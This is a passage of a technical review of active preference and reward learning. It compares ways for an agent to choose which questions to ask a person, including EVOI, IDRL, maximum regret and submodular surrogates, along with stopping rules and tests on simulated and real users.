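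Uncertainty(s) = (1/|A|) Σ_a h(P(a is the best action in s))

where |A| is the number of actions and h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no fact with probability p. The full method also handles ties between actions.

This score ignores details of the reward function that never affect the best action. But it also ignores how likely the system is to reach the state and how much reward it would lose by choosing the wrong action there.

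*Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) tested whether these omissions matter by comparing Active Sampling with Expected Myopic Gain, the version of EVOI for whole policies. The agent moved around a 21-by-21 grid (441 states), always starting from the same corner. Two sources on the grid each gave off either reward or punishment, which faded with distance. Each source could be in any of 25 positions, which made 2,500 candidate reward functions. The simulated operator always named the best action.

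They varied the discount factor and measured how much reward the agent lost by not knowing the operator's reward function.

| Discount factor | First question | Later questions, up to the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | EVOI best | EVOI best throughout; Active Sampling about as good as random |
| 0.9 | EVOI best | EVOI ahead of Active Sampling at questions 2 to 4 |
| 0.99 | EVOI best | Active Sampling ahead at questions 4 and 5 |
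| 0.999 | EVOI best | EVOI ahead of Active Sampling again |

EVOI was bound to do best on the first question, on average, because it maximises the benefit of a single answer. Results on later questions depend on which parts of the grid matter. A discount factor of γ gives the agent an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and crossing the grid from corner to corner takes 40 steps.

At a discount factor of 0.2, the horizon is little more than one step, so only the squares near the start matter. EVOI selects questions about those squares, while Active Sampling selects questions about uncertain squares anywhere. At 0.999, the horizon is about 1,000 steps. The agent spends most of them near its goal, so harm on the way there hardly matters, as Cohn and colleagues found. EVOI then selects questions about the area around the goal, while Active Sampling still doesn't favour that area.

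With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps, so rewards along the path and at the destination both matter. No part of the grid is clearly the most important, and EVOI loses its advantage. Both methods choose one question at a time, and here Active Sampling's questions worked better as a set because they were spread more evenly.

### Filtering questions with a cheaper score

In a second test, a simulated car had to learn which of 1,000 reward functions described its operator's driving preferences. Active Sampling also scored each question about 200 times faster than EVOI, which has to compute a new policy for every possible answer. There were infinitely many possible traffic situations, so both methods chose from a random sample of questions.

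When the program had less than about three seconds to choose a question, Active Sampling found better questions because it could check more of them. With more time, EVOI did better and Active Sampling didn't improve, probably because it had already found questions that scored highly but weren't the most valuable.

Cohn and colleagues' hybrid method ranks 16 random questions by Active Sampling, then computes the EVOI of as many as time allows, starting from the top. It did at least as well as either method alone at every time limit.

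They also compared methods over a series of questions, allowing about two seconds to choose each one. The hybrid filtered 16 questions and passed the best two to EVOI. The filter added only about 4% to EVOI's computation, but the hybrid outperformed both Active Sampling with 400 candidates and EVOI with two random candidates. EVOI with four random candidates took twice as long and beat the hybrid after the first two questions.

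The filter can discard a question with very high stakes if its answer is clear in most cases. The hybrid can also fail in the same way as EVOI, because every question that passes the filter may have an EVOI of zero. The program can then use the information score to choose between them.

### Weighing the stakes

Several scores count both uncertainty and how much reward depends on it. One of them, *maximum regret*, was the work of Wilde, Kulić and Smith in 2020. For two possible reward functions R₁ and R₂, with best decisions a₁ and a₂, the score is

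P(R₁) P(R₂) × [R₁(a₁) − R₁(a₂) + R₂(a₂) − R₂(a₁)]

The bracket adds the loss from acting on the first reward function when the second is correct to the loss from the opposite mistake. The system finds the pair with the highest score and asks the person to compare a₁ with a₂. In the three-plan example, the score is 0.6 × 0.4 × (10 + 10) = 4.8, and the system asks "A or B?", which is also the question with the highest EVOI.

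Maximum regret ignores differences that cause no loss of reward. But the program must be able to find the best behaviour for any reward function, which may take a lot of computation, and it can ask only about behaviours that are best for someone. The score also doesn't account for compromises. If plan C were worth 9.9 to everyone, no answer could be worth more than 0.1, yet the score for "A or B?" would still be 4.8.

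Lindner and colleagues considered measuring information about which policy is best, but found two problems. The number of possible policies is usually too large to track. It is also wasteful to find out which of two policies is better if they would bring almost the same reward. *Information Directed Reward Learning* (IDRL) therefore measures information about the difference in reward:

1. Draw several reward functions from the belief and find a good policy for each, to make a list of candidates.
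2. Choose the two candidates, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in long-run reward, G(π₁) − G(π₂), is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference.

The question can be of any type, such as a rating of one state or a comparison of two clips. In the food-collecting robot example, the cherry adds the same amount to both routes, so it cancels out of the difference between them.

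IDRL did much better than the other scores in the corridor tests, which used a simulated swimming robot and a simulated four-legged one. The table gives the average regret after 20 questions.

| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, new candidates for every question | **2.4** | **2.2** |
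| IDRL, one list of candidates throughout | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL didn't necessarily learn a more accurate reward function overall, but its remaining errors mattered less. It took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods. Making the list of candidate policies only once reduced this to 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the other, but quality fell considerably. An old list may contain policies that earlier answers have already ruled out, so the system can use up questions on how much worse those policies are.

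The advantage was smaller or absent in other experiments. In a simple driving task, IDRL was only slightly better than information gain. On standard simulated movement tasks with neural-network reward models, it learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions in a few tasks. Lindner and colleagues also warn that a reward function learned for one environment may not work well in another.

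### Choosing what counts as similar

The method of Ellis and colleagues lets the designer say which differences matter. The designer supplies a function f(R, R′) that measures how well two reward functions agree, for example in how they rank trajectories in the setting where the robot will work. The score is

Score(q) = Σ_r P(r | q) E[f(R, R′) | r]

where R and R′ are two independent draws from the belief after answer r. One draw stands in for the person's true reward function and the other for the one the system might learn. When all the remaining reward functions lead to the same behaviour, further questions can't improve the score.

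A program doesn't need new samples for every possible answer. By Bayes' rule, it can compute the score from one set of reward functions drawn from the present belief:

Score(q) = Σ_r E[P(r | q, R) P(r | q, R′) f(R, R′)] / P(r | q)

A designer who cares about decisions could set f to the negative of the reward lost by acting on R′ when the person has R. In the seven-outcome example, the average loss between two random types is 0.60. An answer about outcome 1 lowers it to 0.41 on average, so the question improves the score by 0.19, even though its EVOI is 0.

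The next table compares the scores for the two questions in that example. For IDRL, the most uncertain difference is between two opposite gambles, such as 1 and 4.

| Score | "Do you like outcome 1?" | "Is outcome 7 worth more than 0.75?" |
|---|---|---|
| EVOI | 0 | 0 |
| Volume removal | 0.44 | **0.50** |
| Information gain about the reward function | 0.92 bits | **1.00 bits** |
| Information gain about the best gamble | **0.92 bits** | 0 |
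| Information about the difference in reward (IDRL) | **0.58 bits** | 0 |
| Improvement in agreement, with f based on loss | **0.19** | 0 |

Only the last three make the useful question look better than the useless one.

Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f, mostly on problems where the questions and the final task came from different settings. In one test, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, and the answers had to work for a different model of arm. All three versions did better than information gain on all three measures of agreement. In another test, the system learned what makes writing good from comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum. The two versions of f that were suitable for this test both beat information gain.

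In the writing test, the version of f that matched one of the measures unexpectedly did worse on that measure than the other version. Ellis and colleagues suspect that choosing one question at a time caused this, since the matching version had been ahead after the first few questions. All these tests used simulated people.

### When greedy choice is provably good

None of these scores plans ahead, so it would help to know when choosing greedily, one question at a time, is good enough. *Adaptive submodularity* is a sufficient condition. Let Δ(q | h) be the expected gain from asking q after a history h of questions and answers. An objective is adaptive submodular if

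Δ(q | h) ≥ Δ(q | h′) whenever h′ continues h

Suppose an earlier answer can never make a question more useful, and a question's expected gain is never negative. Golovin and Krause proved in 2011 that greedy choice then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best plan with the same number of questions would achieve, even if that plan adapts to the answers.

EVOI generally lacks this property, because one answer can make another question valuable. In the seven-outcome example, the value of "Do you like outcome 2?" rises from 0 to 0.20 after the person says yes to outcome 1.

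Information gain also lacks this property. "Do you like outcome 3?" gives 0.92 bits about the person's type at the start, but 1 bit if the person has already said no to outcome 1. Averaged over both answers about outcome 1, the gain from asking about outcome 3 falls to 0.67 bits. Ordinary submodularity requires only that the gain not rise on average, which is enough for a fixed list of questions but not for a system that adapts to each answer.

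This distinction has caused some confusion about what information gain guarantees. Bıyık and colleagues derived a guarantee for it from ordinary submodularity. Ellis and colleagues report that it has no known guarantee, as *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* had already noted. Greedy information gain can still perform well without one, and it found the best possible plan in the seven-outcome example. Ellis and colleagues' own method has the 63% guarantee only for choices of f that make the objective adaptive submodular, and they don't show that the choices they tested meet this condition.

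### Surrogates built for the guarantee

Another approach replaces EVOI with a *surrogate*, an objective designed to have the property and still lead to a good decision. Golovin, Krause and Ray developed one that groups the possible reward functions by their best decision and draws a line between every two in different groups. Each line is weighted by the product of the two functions' initial probabilities. An answer cuts a line if it rules out the reward function at either end, and the system asks the question expected to cut the most weight. When no lines remain, all the remaining reward functions have the same best decision, so the system can choose it.

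In Boutilier's example, 15 lines of equal weight connect the six types. A yes to "Do you like outcome 1?" leaves one line and a no leaves six, so the question cuts 10.7 lines on average. The same is true of "Do you like outcome 3?" at the start. After a no to outcome 1, that question cuts only five lines, and after a yes it cuts none. Earlier answers can lower its score but never raise it.

*Decision-region* methods extend this idea to decisions that are good enough. A decision's region is the set of reward functions for which it is acceptable, and regions may overlap. The system stops asking questions when all the remaining reward functions lie in one region. In the three-plan example, if the designer accepts a loss of 3, the system doesn't need to ask anything, because plan C is acceptable for everyone. With a smaller tolerance, the system has to find out whether the person wants A or B.

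These surrogates can also waste questions if the list of reward functions is too detailed. Suppose the list contains two versions of each type, one with outcome 7 above 0.75 and one with it below. The question about outcome 7 rules out half the list, so it cuts 75% of the lines, while the question about outcome 1 cuts 71%. The program should first merge reward functions whose differences can't affect the decision.

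A guarantee is easier to obtain when the score doesn't depend on the answers. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe each comparison by a vector x, the difference between the features of its two trajectories. They choose a batch of comparisons to maximise

log det(V + Σ x xᵀ)

where V is a matrix that summarises the earlier questions. The score is high when the new comparisons cover combinations of features that earlier ones did not. It is submodular in the ordinary sense, which is enough here, so greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the best score for the batch. People can also answer all the questions in a batch at the same time.

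In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, this method reached the highest reward of the three versions tested, with significantly fewer questions. However, the formula gives a high score to a pair of very different trajectories even if it is obvious which one the person would prefer. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce wasted questions in another way, by generating the trajectories from policies that might be good for the person.

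### Recent work on choosing a target

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of target can matter. It considers two treatments for Parkinson's disease that differ in their effects on 13 outcomes, such as tremor and cognition. Clinicians compare descriptions of patients' outcomes, and the system learns how they weigh one symptom against another. It then estimates, for each kind of patient, the probability that the first treatment's result would be preferable to the second's.

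The system asks the question that gives the most information about this probability, averaged over the patients it will treat. A question with an uncertain answer can still score zero if the answer is unrelated to which treatment is better. The table gives the average squared error in the estimated probability, multiplied by 1,000, after 80 comparisons by a simulated clinician.

| What the score targets | Tiny difference between treatments | Mild difference | Strong difference |
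|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random questions) | 2.9 | 10.6 | 24.3 |
| The clinician's preferences as a whole | 1.3 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| Each relevant comparison separately | **1.1** | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| The treatment probability | 1.3 | **2.4** | **1.3** |

All the methods used the same model of the clinician, so the differences in their results come from the choice of questions. When the treatments differed mildly, the targeted method had about a quarter of the regret of the method that learned preferences as a whole. When the difference was tiny, the three scores were effectively tied.

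The decision depends only on whether the probability is above 50%, but Giordani and colleagues' score also counts information about whether it is 80% or 90%.

A good target doesn't help if the system is confident in something false. For example, a robot misled by demonstrations uses its first questions to correct its belief. Merker and colleagues' method first identifies the features the person neglected and makes the robot's belief about them uninformative. It also sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. Choosing questions by ordinary information gain then leads to questions about what the robot still needs to learn.

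In simulation, this correction improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten, compared with information gain on the original belief. It also outperformed keeping the original belief and scoring only information about the neglected features. In a study with 12 people, the correction significantly improved what the robot learned. Telling people which feature to concentrate on also significantly improved it, and the two methods worked better together.

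When instructions tell a person to concentrate on one feature, the answers don't show how to balance it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the results with such instructions improved over the first few questions and then got worse. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

### Neural-network reward models

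All the information scores need a belief over reward functions, which is hard to maintain when the reward function is a neural network with thousands of parameters or more. A common solution is to train several networks separately and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. This takes a lot of computation, especially if the system retrains them all after every answer.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a faster method, PreferenceEKF. It first trains one network on a small set of comparisons and records how the network's parameters change. It uses this record to find 200 directions in which to vary the parameters, and it keeps a normal distribution over positions along those directions. After each answer, it updates the distribution using only that answer. It can then draw 100 networks from the distribution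 to estimate the information gain of the next question.

On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, PreferenceEKF was about five times faster than training five separate networks. It predicted held-out comparisons as well as or better than four other methods. When questions were chosen by information gain, all five methods did at least as well as with random questions. With each of the two other scores that Zhou and Biyik tried, at least one method did worse than with random questions.

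However, the better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour when Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the reward models learned with active questions. All the methods performed similarly, matching or falling slightly below policies trained on the true reward function. The extra accuracy may have been on comparisons that didn't affect which policy was best, or every method may already have learned enough. It is also unclear whether the approach works for the much larger reward models built from language models.

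## Setting the stopping rule and testing the selector

Under myopic selection, a system stops asking when the highest EVOI falls below the query cost. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, apply this rule to a program that negotiates energy deals for a householder called Alice. The program must choose which of two offers to send to a neighbour first. Suppose one offer is worth 0.7 to Alice, and the other is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.5 to 1. The program would send the uncertain offer first, because it is worth 0.75 on average.

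The program can also ask Alice whether the uncertain offer is worth more than 0.75 to her. If she says no, the offer's average value falls to 0.625 and the program sends the certain offer first. If the neighbour accepts each offer with a probability of 0.8, the question is worth 0.024, so the program should ask it only if the query cost is lower than that. If the certain offer were worth less than 0.625, neither answer would change the order and the question would be worth nothing.

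In simulated negotiations, this rule led to fewer questions as the query cost rose. At every cost that Baarslag and Kaisers tried, it did better than asking a fixed number of questions chosen to reduce uncertainty.

Errors in the score can make the program stop asking too early or too late. It stops too early if answers are useful only in combination, if it calculates values as if the person's preferences will be known after this step, or if it underestimates how reliable people's answers are. It stops too late if the same information would arrive without asking, if sampling error inflates the highest score, or if it overestimates how reliable people's answers are.

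Sampling error does more damage when a robot recalculates its scores throughout a task. If sampling error has a 10% chance at each step of raising a worthless question's score above the query cost, the robot would ask roughly five needless questions over 50 steps.

The query cost should include the time people spend waiting. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* reports a 15-person study in which the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait. A slower method that finds slightly better questions may therefore not be worth using. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) reports that removing the query cost entirely from an agent that learns preferences for later web tasks made it ask 1.79 times as many questions and lowered its net utility.

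### Stopping when there is little left to learn

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop when the difference is negative for every question. They present this as the optimal stopping rule for a robot that maximises information gain. Their proof adds up the information from a list of questions and shows that no list can be worth its cost if no single question is.

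The proof doesn't cover a system that chooses each question based on earlier answers. In Boutilier's seven-outcome example, suppose each question carries a penalty of 0.95 bits. The best first question gives only 0.92 bits of information about the person's type, so the rule stops the system before it asks anything. But the best series of questions gives 2.585 bits and takes 2.67 questions on average, for an average penalty of 2.53 bits, so asking the series would yield a net gain of 0.05 bits.

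A larger problem is that the rule does not depend on the decision. If a question costs less than 1 bit, a system learning the whole reward function may never stop asking about outcome 7. Rules that stop when the set of possible reward functions is small enough have the same problem, as in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026).

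It is also hard to know how many bits a person's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues set the cost using 100 simulated people. For each one, they found the cost that would have stopped the questions when learning levelled off, then applied the average to 100 new simulated people. The rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. They didn't measure whether this was also the best point for the robot's behaviour.

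### Tuned thresholds and fixed budgets

Tuning the threshold to give a suitable number of questions, as Myers and colleagues did, can compensate for a bias that affects all scores equally. If every score is half its true value, halving the threshold leads to the same questions as correct scores would.

Changing the stopping threshold cannot fix a wrong ranking of questions. In the earlier 50-step task, an answer worth 2 had a known-after-this-step score of only 0.04. A preference that matters at just one step can have the same score and actually be worth 0.04. With a query cost of 0.05, the robot should ask only the first question, but any threshold on this score treats the two alike. The average number of questions may look reasonable even when the robot is asking the wrong ones.

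A fixed budget is simpler, because the designer doesn't have to quantify the burden of each question and people know in advance how long the session will take. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) asked each participant for 40 comparisons between game controller vibrations, which took just under 13 minutes on average. But some people need more questions than others. With Chajewska and colleagues' program, a budget of 9 questions would cut the hardest cases short, and a budget of 16 would waste most people's time.

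If the budget covers questions of different lengths, the system can choose the question with the highest value per unit of cost. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) uses such a ratio to choose between simple comparisons, more demanding questions about trade-offs, and evaluations of new options. In the earlier choice between a careful answer and a quick one, the careful answer is worth 1.5 per unit of cost and the quick answer 10. The ratio therefore favours the quick answer, which is the better one to start with, while EVOI minus cost favours the careful one. But the ratio doesn't show when to stop, because it is positive for any question with some value.

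### Checking pairs before stopping

To avoid stopping too early, a system can score pairs of questions, but only when no single question is worth asking. It then stops if no pair is worth asking either. With 28 possible questions, there are 406 pairs to score, including each question asked twice.

In the three-plan example with 60% reliability, suppose the system can ask only "A or B?" and each question subtracts 0.05 from the payoff. The one-step rule asks nothing and gets 7. A pair of answers adds 0.20 to the expected payoff, more than the 0.10 subtracted for asking, so the check makes the system start asking. If it repeats the check whenever the one-step rule would stop, it asks three questions on average and gets 7.25 after deductions.

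The check fails when changing the decision takes three answers, as it does at 55% reliability. It also can't correct scores that are too high, because it only adds questions.

### Test 1: compare predicted and realised gain

A designer can test a selector on simulated people whose reward functions are known. The method that Cohn and colleagues used in 2010 has four steps:

1. Draw a possible world from the agent's initial belief.
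2. Answer the agent's question according to that world, and let the agent choose a new policy.
3. Measure how much better the new policy does in that world than the old one.
4. Repeat this for many worlds, and compare the average improvement with the predicted gain.

They used this method to obtain the realised gain of 0.0202 for transition questions in the tree, averaging ten experiments with 10,000 worlds each. The predicted gain was 0.0212.

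The test needs this many simulated people because the gain varies widely from one person to another. In the three-plan example with 80% reliability, asking "A or B?" gains 3 for four people in five and loses 7 for the fifth. The average gain is 1.0, with a standard error of 0.4 for 100 simulated people and 0.04 for 10,000.

The average predicted gain can also be right when the ranking of questions is wrong, so the designer should compare predicted and realised gains for many questions. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, the rank correlation between predicted and true values was only 0.215, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The agent still did better than one that asked nothing, so even a weak ranking can be useful, but a better one might have added much more.

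### Test 2: compare two greedy questions with the best fixed pair

Cohn and colleagues also tested whether choosing one question at a time works when the agent can ask two. The agent chose a question, heard the answer, and then chose another in the same way. They compared the result with every fixed pair of questions.

| Questions about | Two random questions | Two greedy questions | Best fixed pair |
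|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions in the tree | 0.0254 | **0.0386** | 0.0379 |
| Transitions in the grid | 0.640 | 1.17 | **1.25** |
| Rewards in the tree | 0.0907 | 0.0960 | **0.0968** |
| Rewards in the grid | 1.60 | **2.31** | 2.13 |

Greedy choice can do better than a fixed pair of questions because the agent can choose the second question based on the first answer. It can also do worse, because the agent chooses the first question without planning for the second.

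If greedy choice does worse than the best fixed pair of questions, the selector is missing at least the difference in value, which is about 6% for transitions in the grid. If it does as well or better, it may still be far from the best plan. In the earlier example where an eleventh question reveals which of ten others matters, two greedy questions and the best fixed pair each lead to the correct choice only 55% of the time, while a plan that adapts to the first answer always does. The test should therefore also include plans that choose the second question based on the first answer, if there are few enough possible answers to try every such plan.

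### Test 3: solve a small version exactly

When there are only a few reward functions and questions, a program can use the Bellman equation to find the best plan. In Boutilier's example, if answers are error-free and the system needs to learn only the person's type, each belief is a set of types that are still possible. There are only 63 such sets, so the program can quickly calculate that the one-step rule loses 0.147.

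The three-plan example is also easy to solve if the system can ask only "A or B?", because the belief then depends only on how far one answer leads the other. At 60% reliability and a cost of 0.05, the best stopping rule is to keep asking until "A" leads by five answers or "B" by seven. This takes 24 questions on average and is worth 7.99 after costs. The check on pairs therefore achieves only about a quarter of the possible gain.

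The small version should keep the features that could mislead the selector, such as a safe compromise, questions that are useful only together, or a chance to ask later. Otherwise the selector may do well on the small version but badly on the real task.

### Test 4: change the conditions

The exact solution is best only if its assumptions are true, and the plan with 24 questions assumes that the person's mistakes are independent. The table shows the average reward, after query costs, if the mistakes are independent and if the person instead gives the same answer every time.

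| Stopping rule | Independent mistakes | The same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| One-step rule | 7.00 | **7.00** |
| One-step rule with a check on pairs | 7.25 | 6.86 |
| Best plan if mistakes are independent | **7.99** | 5.70 |

The check on pairs gains less than the full plan when the assumption is right, but loses much less when it is wrong.

The designer should also test the selector on simulated people whose mistakes follow a pattern. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* describes simulated people with several biases demonstrating what they wanted. Fitting the precision β to their behaviour helped when they gave too little weight to the future or concentrated on the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. The researchers also used the correct β to choose questions and a wrong one to interpret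 the answers, and vice versa. This shows which step causes the harm.

The designer should also vary whether the person is available later, since that determined which kind of value worked better in the fork and lunch examples. The simulations should also include information that arrives without being asked for, as Cohn and colleagues' did.

The budget and query cost need testing too. In one of Burnat's simulations, each trade-off question cost more than the last, to represent fatigue. At the highest rate of increase, the number of questions of both types fell from 159 to 70, and average regret rose from 0 to 0.14. If a selector asks just as many questions when they cost more, the program may be using the cost incorrectly.

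### Test 5: plot return against the number of questions

The last test is to run the selector with many thresholds and plot the average return against the average number of questions. Multiplying every score by the same factor only moves the selector along this curve, while ranking the questions wrongly lowers the curve. Comparing two methods by their curves is therefore fairer than comparing them at one threshold each. The designer should choose the final threshold with one group of simulated people and measure its performance with another.

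A plot of remaining uncertainty can't replace this one, because questions chosen to reduce uncertainty can still lead to poor behaviour, as they did for the simulated swimming robot.

The best place to stop is where the return minus the query cost is highest. In Cohn and colleagues' grid, each question about transitions generally added less to the return than the one before, so the net return rose at first and then fell. It peaked earlier when questions cost more. If a curve stays flat for the first few questions and then rises, the answers are probably complementary and the one-step rule is likely to stop too soon.

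The test problem also has to be hard enough to show differences between methods. On Burnat's easier problems, every method had almost no regret, even the one that asked no preference questions. On the hardest, QUIVER's regret averaged 2.82, compared with 3.77 for the method without questions. But there were only five runs, and QUIVER's results had a standard deviation of 1.4, so the difference could be due to chance.

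### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The system asks nothing although a wrong decision would be costly | Answers are useful only together; the score counts only the next action; β is too low | Score pairs of questions; include the benefit to later actions; refit β |
| It repeats the same question | The score measures uncertainty that the answer doesn't reduce; the model treats repeated mistakes as independent | Score the effect on the decision; simulate people who repeat their mistakes |
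| It asks long before the answer matters | The score assumes that the system can't ask later | Compare asking now with asking at the next step |
| Predicted gains don't arrive | Sampling error; choosing the highest of many noisy scores; β is too high; the same information arrives anyway | Rescore the chosen question with new samples; refit β; simulate the later information |
| It asks a reasonable number of questions but its decisions are poor | A tuned threshold hides a wrong ranking | Compare its ranking with the exact solution of a small version |

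Test 1 can show why a gain is missing. If the gain is missing even for people simulated from the system's own belief and response model, the program or its sampling is at fault. If the gain appears for simulated people but not for real people, the belief or the response model is wrong.

### What simulated people can't show

Most published tests use simulated people whose answers follow the response model exactly. Baarslag and Kaisers' simulated user always tells the truth, and Burnat's makes random mistakes of the type included in the model. Such tests can reveal programming errors and how much is lost by not planning ahead, but not whether real people make different mistakes, tire or change their minds. Bıyık and colleagues tested their stopping rule only in simulation, and the people in their user studies answered a fixed number of questions.

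Recent results with real people are encouraging but limited. After the 40 comparisons in the vibration study, Zhang and colleagues had each of their 13 participants make four more. The system correctly predicted 92.3% of these choices, or 48 of 52. Some were easy, such as the vibration with the highest predicted value against the one with the lowest, and one in four repeated an earlier pair with the positions swapped. Participants also designed their own favourite vibrations by hand. On average, the system ranked these above 81% of all possible vibrations, so it had learned only roughly what people liked.

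The study didn't compare different ways of choosing questions or different stopping points, so it doesn't show that 40 was the right number of questions. Zhang and colleagues didn't model fatigue or changes in preference during the session. They note that when two vibrations are nearly identical, the answer is mostly noise, which limits how much a longer session could add.

Results from the driving study by Myers and colleagues favoured EVOI over simpler methods, but neither that study nor the vibration study compared an answer's predicted value with the benefit the person received.

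Repeating a question is a simple way to test real people's consistency, but consistent answers may still be wrong. Someone who is right 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes will give the same answer twice only 68% of the time. Someone equally accurate whose mistakes persist will give the same answer every time, so only a calibration task can show how often that person is right.

Measuring the realised gain is harder because a real person's reward function is unknown. One option is to show the person the decision the system would have made without their answers and the one it made with them, unlabelled, and ask which they prefer. Bıyık and colleagues used a similar comparison to judge two ways of choosing questions. If people often prefer the decision made without their answers, the system is either asking unhelpful questions or misinterpreting the replies.
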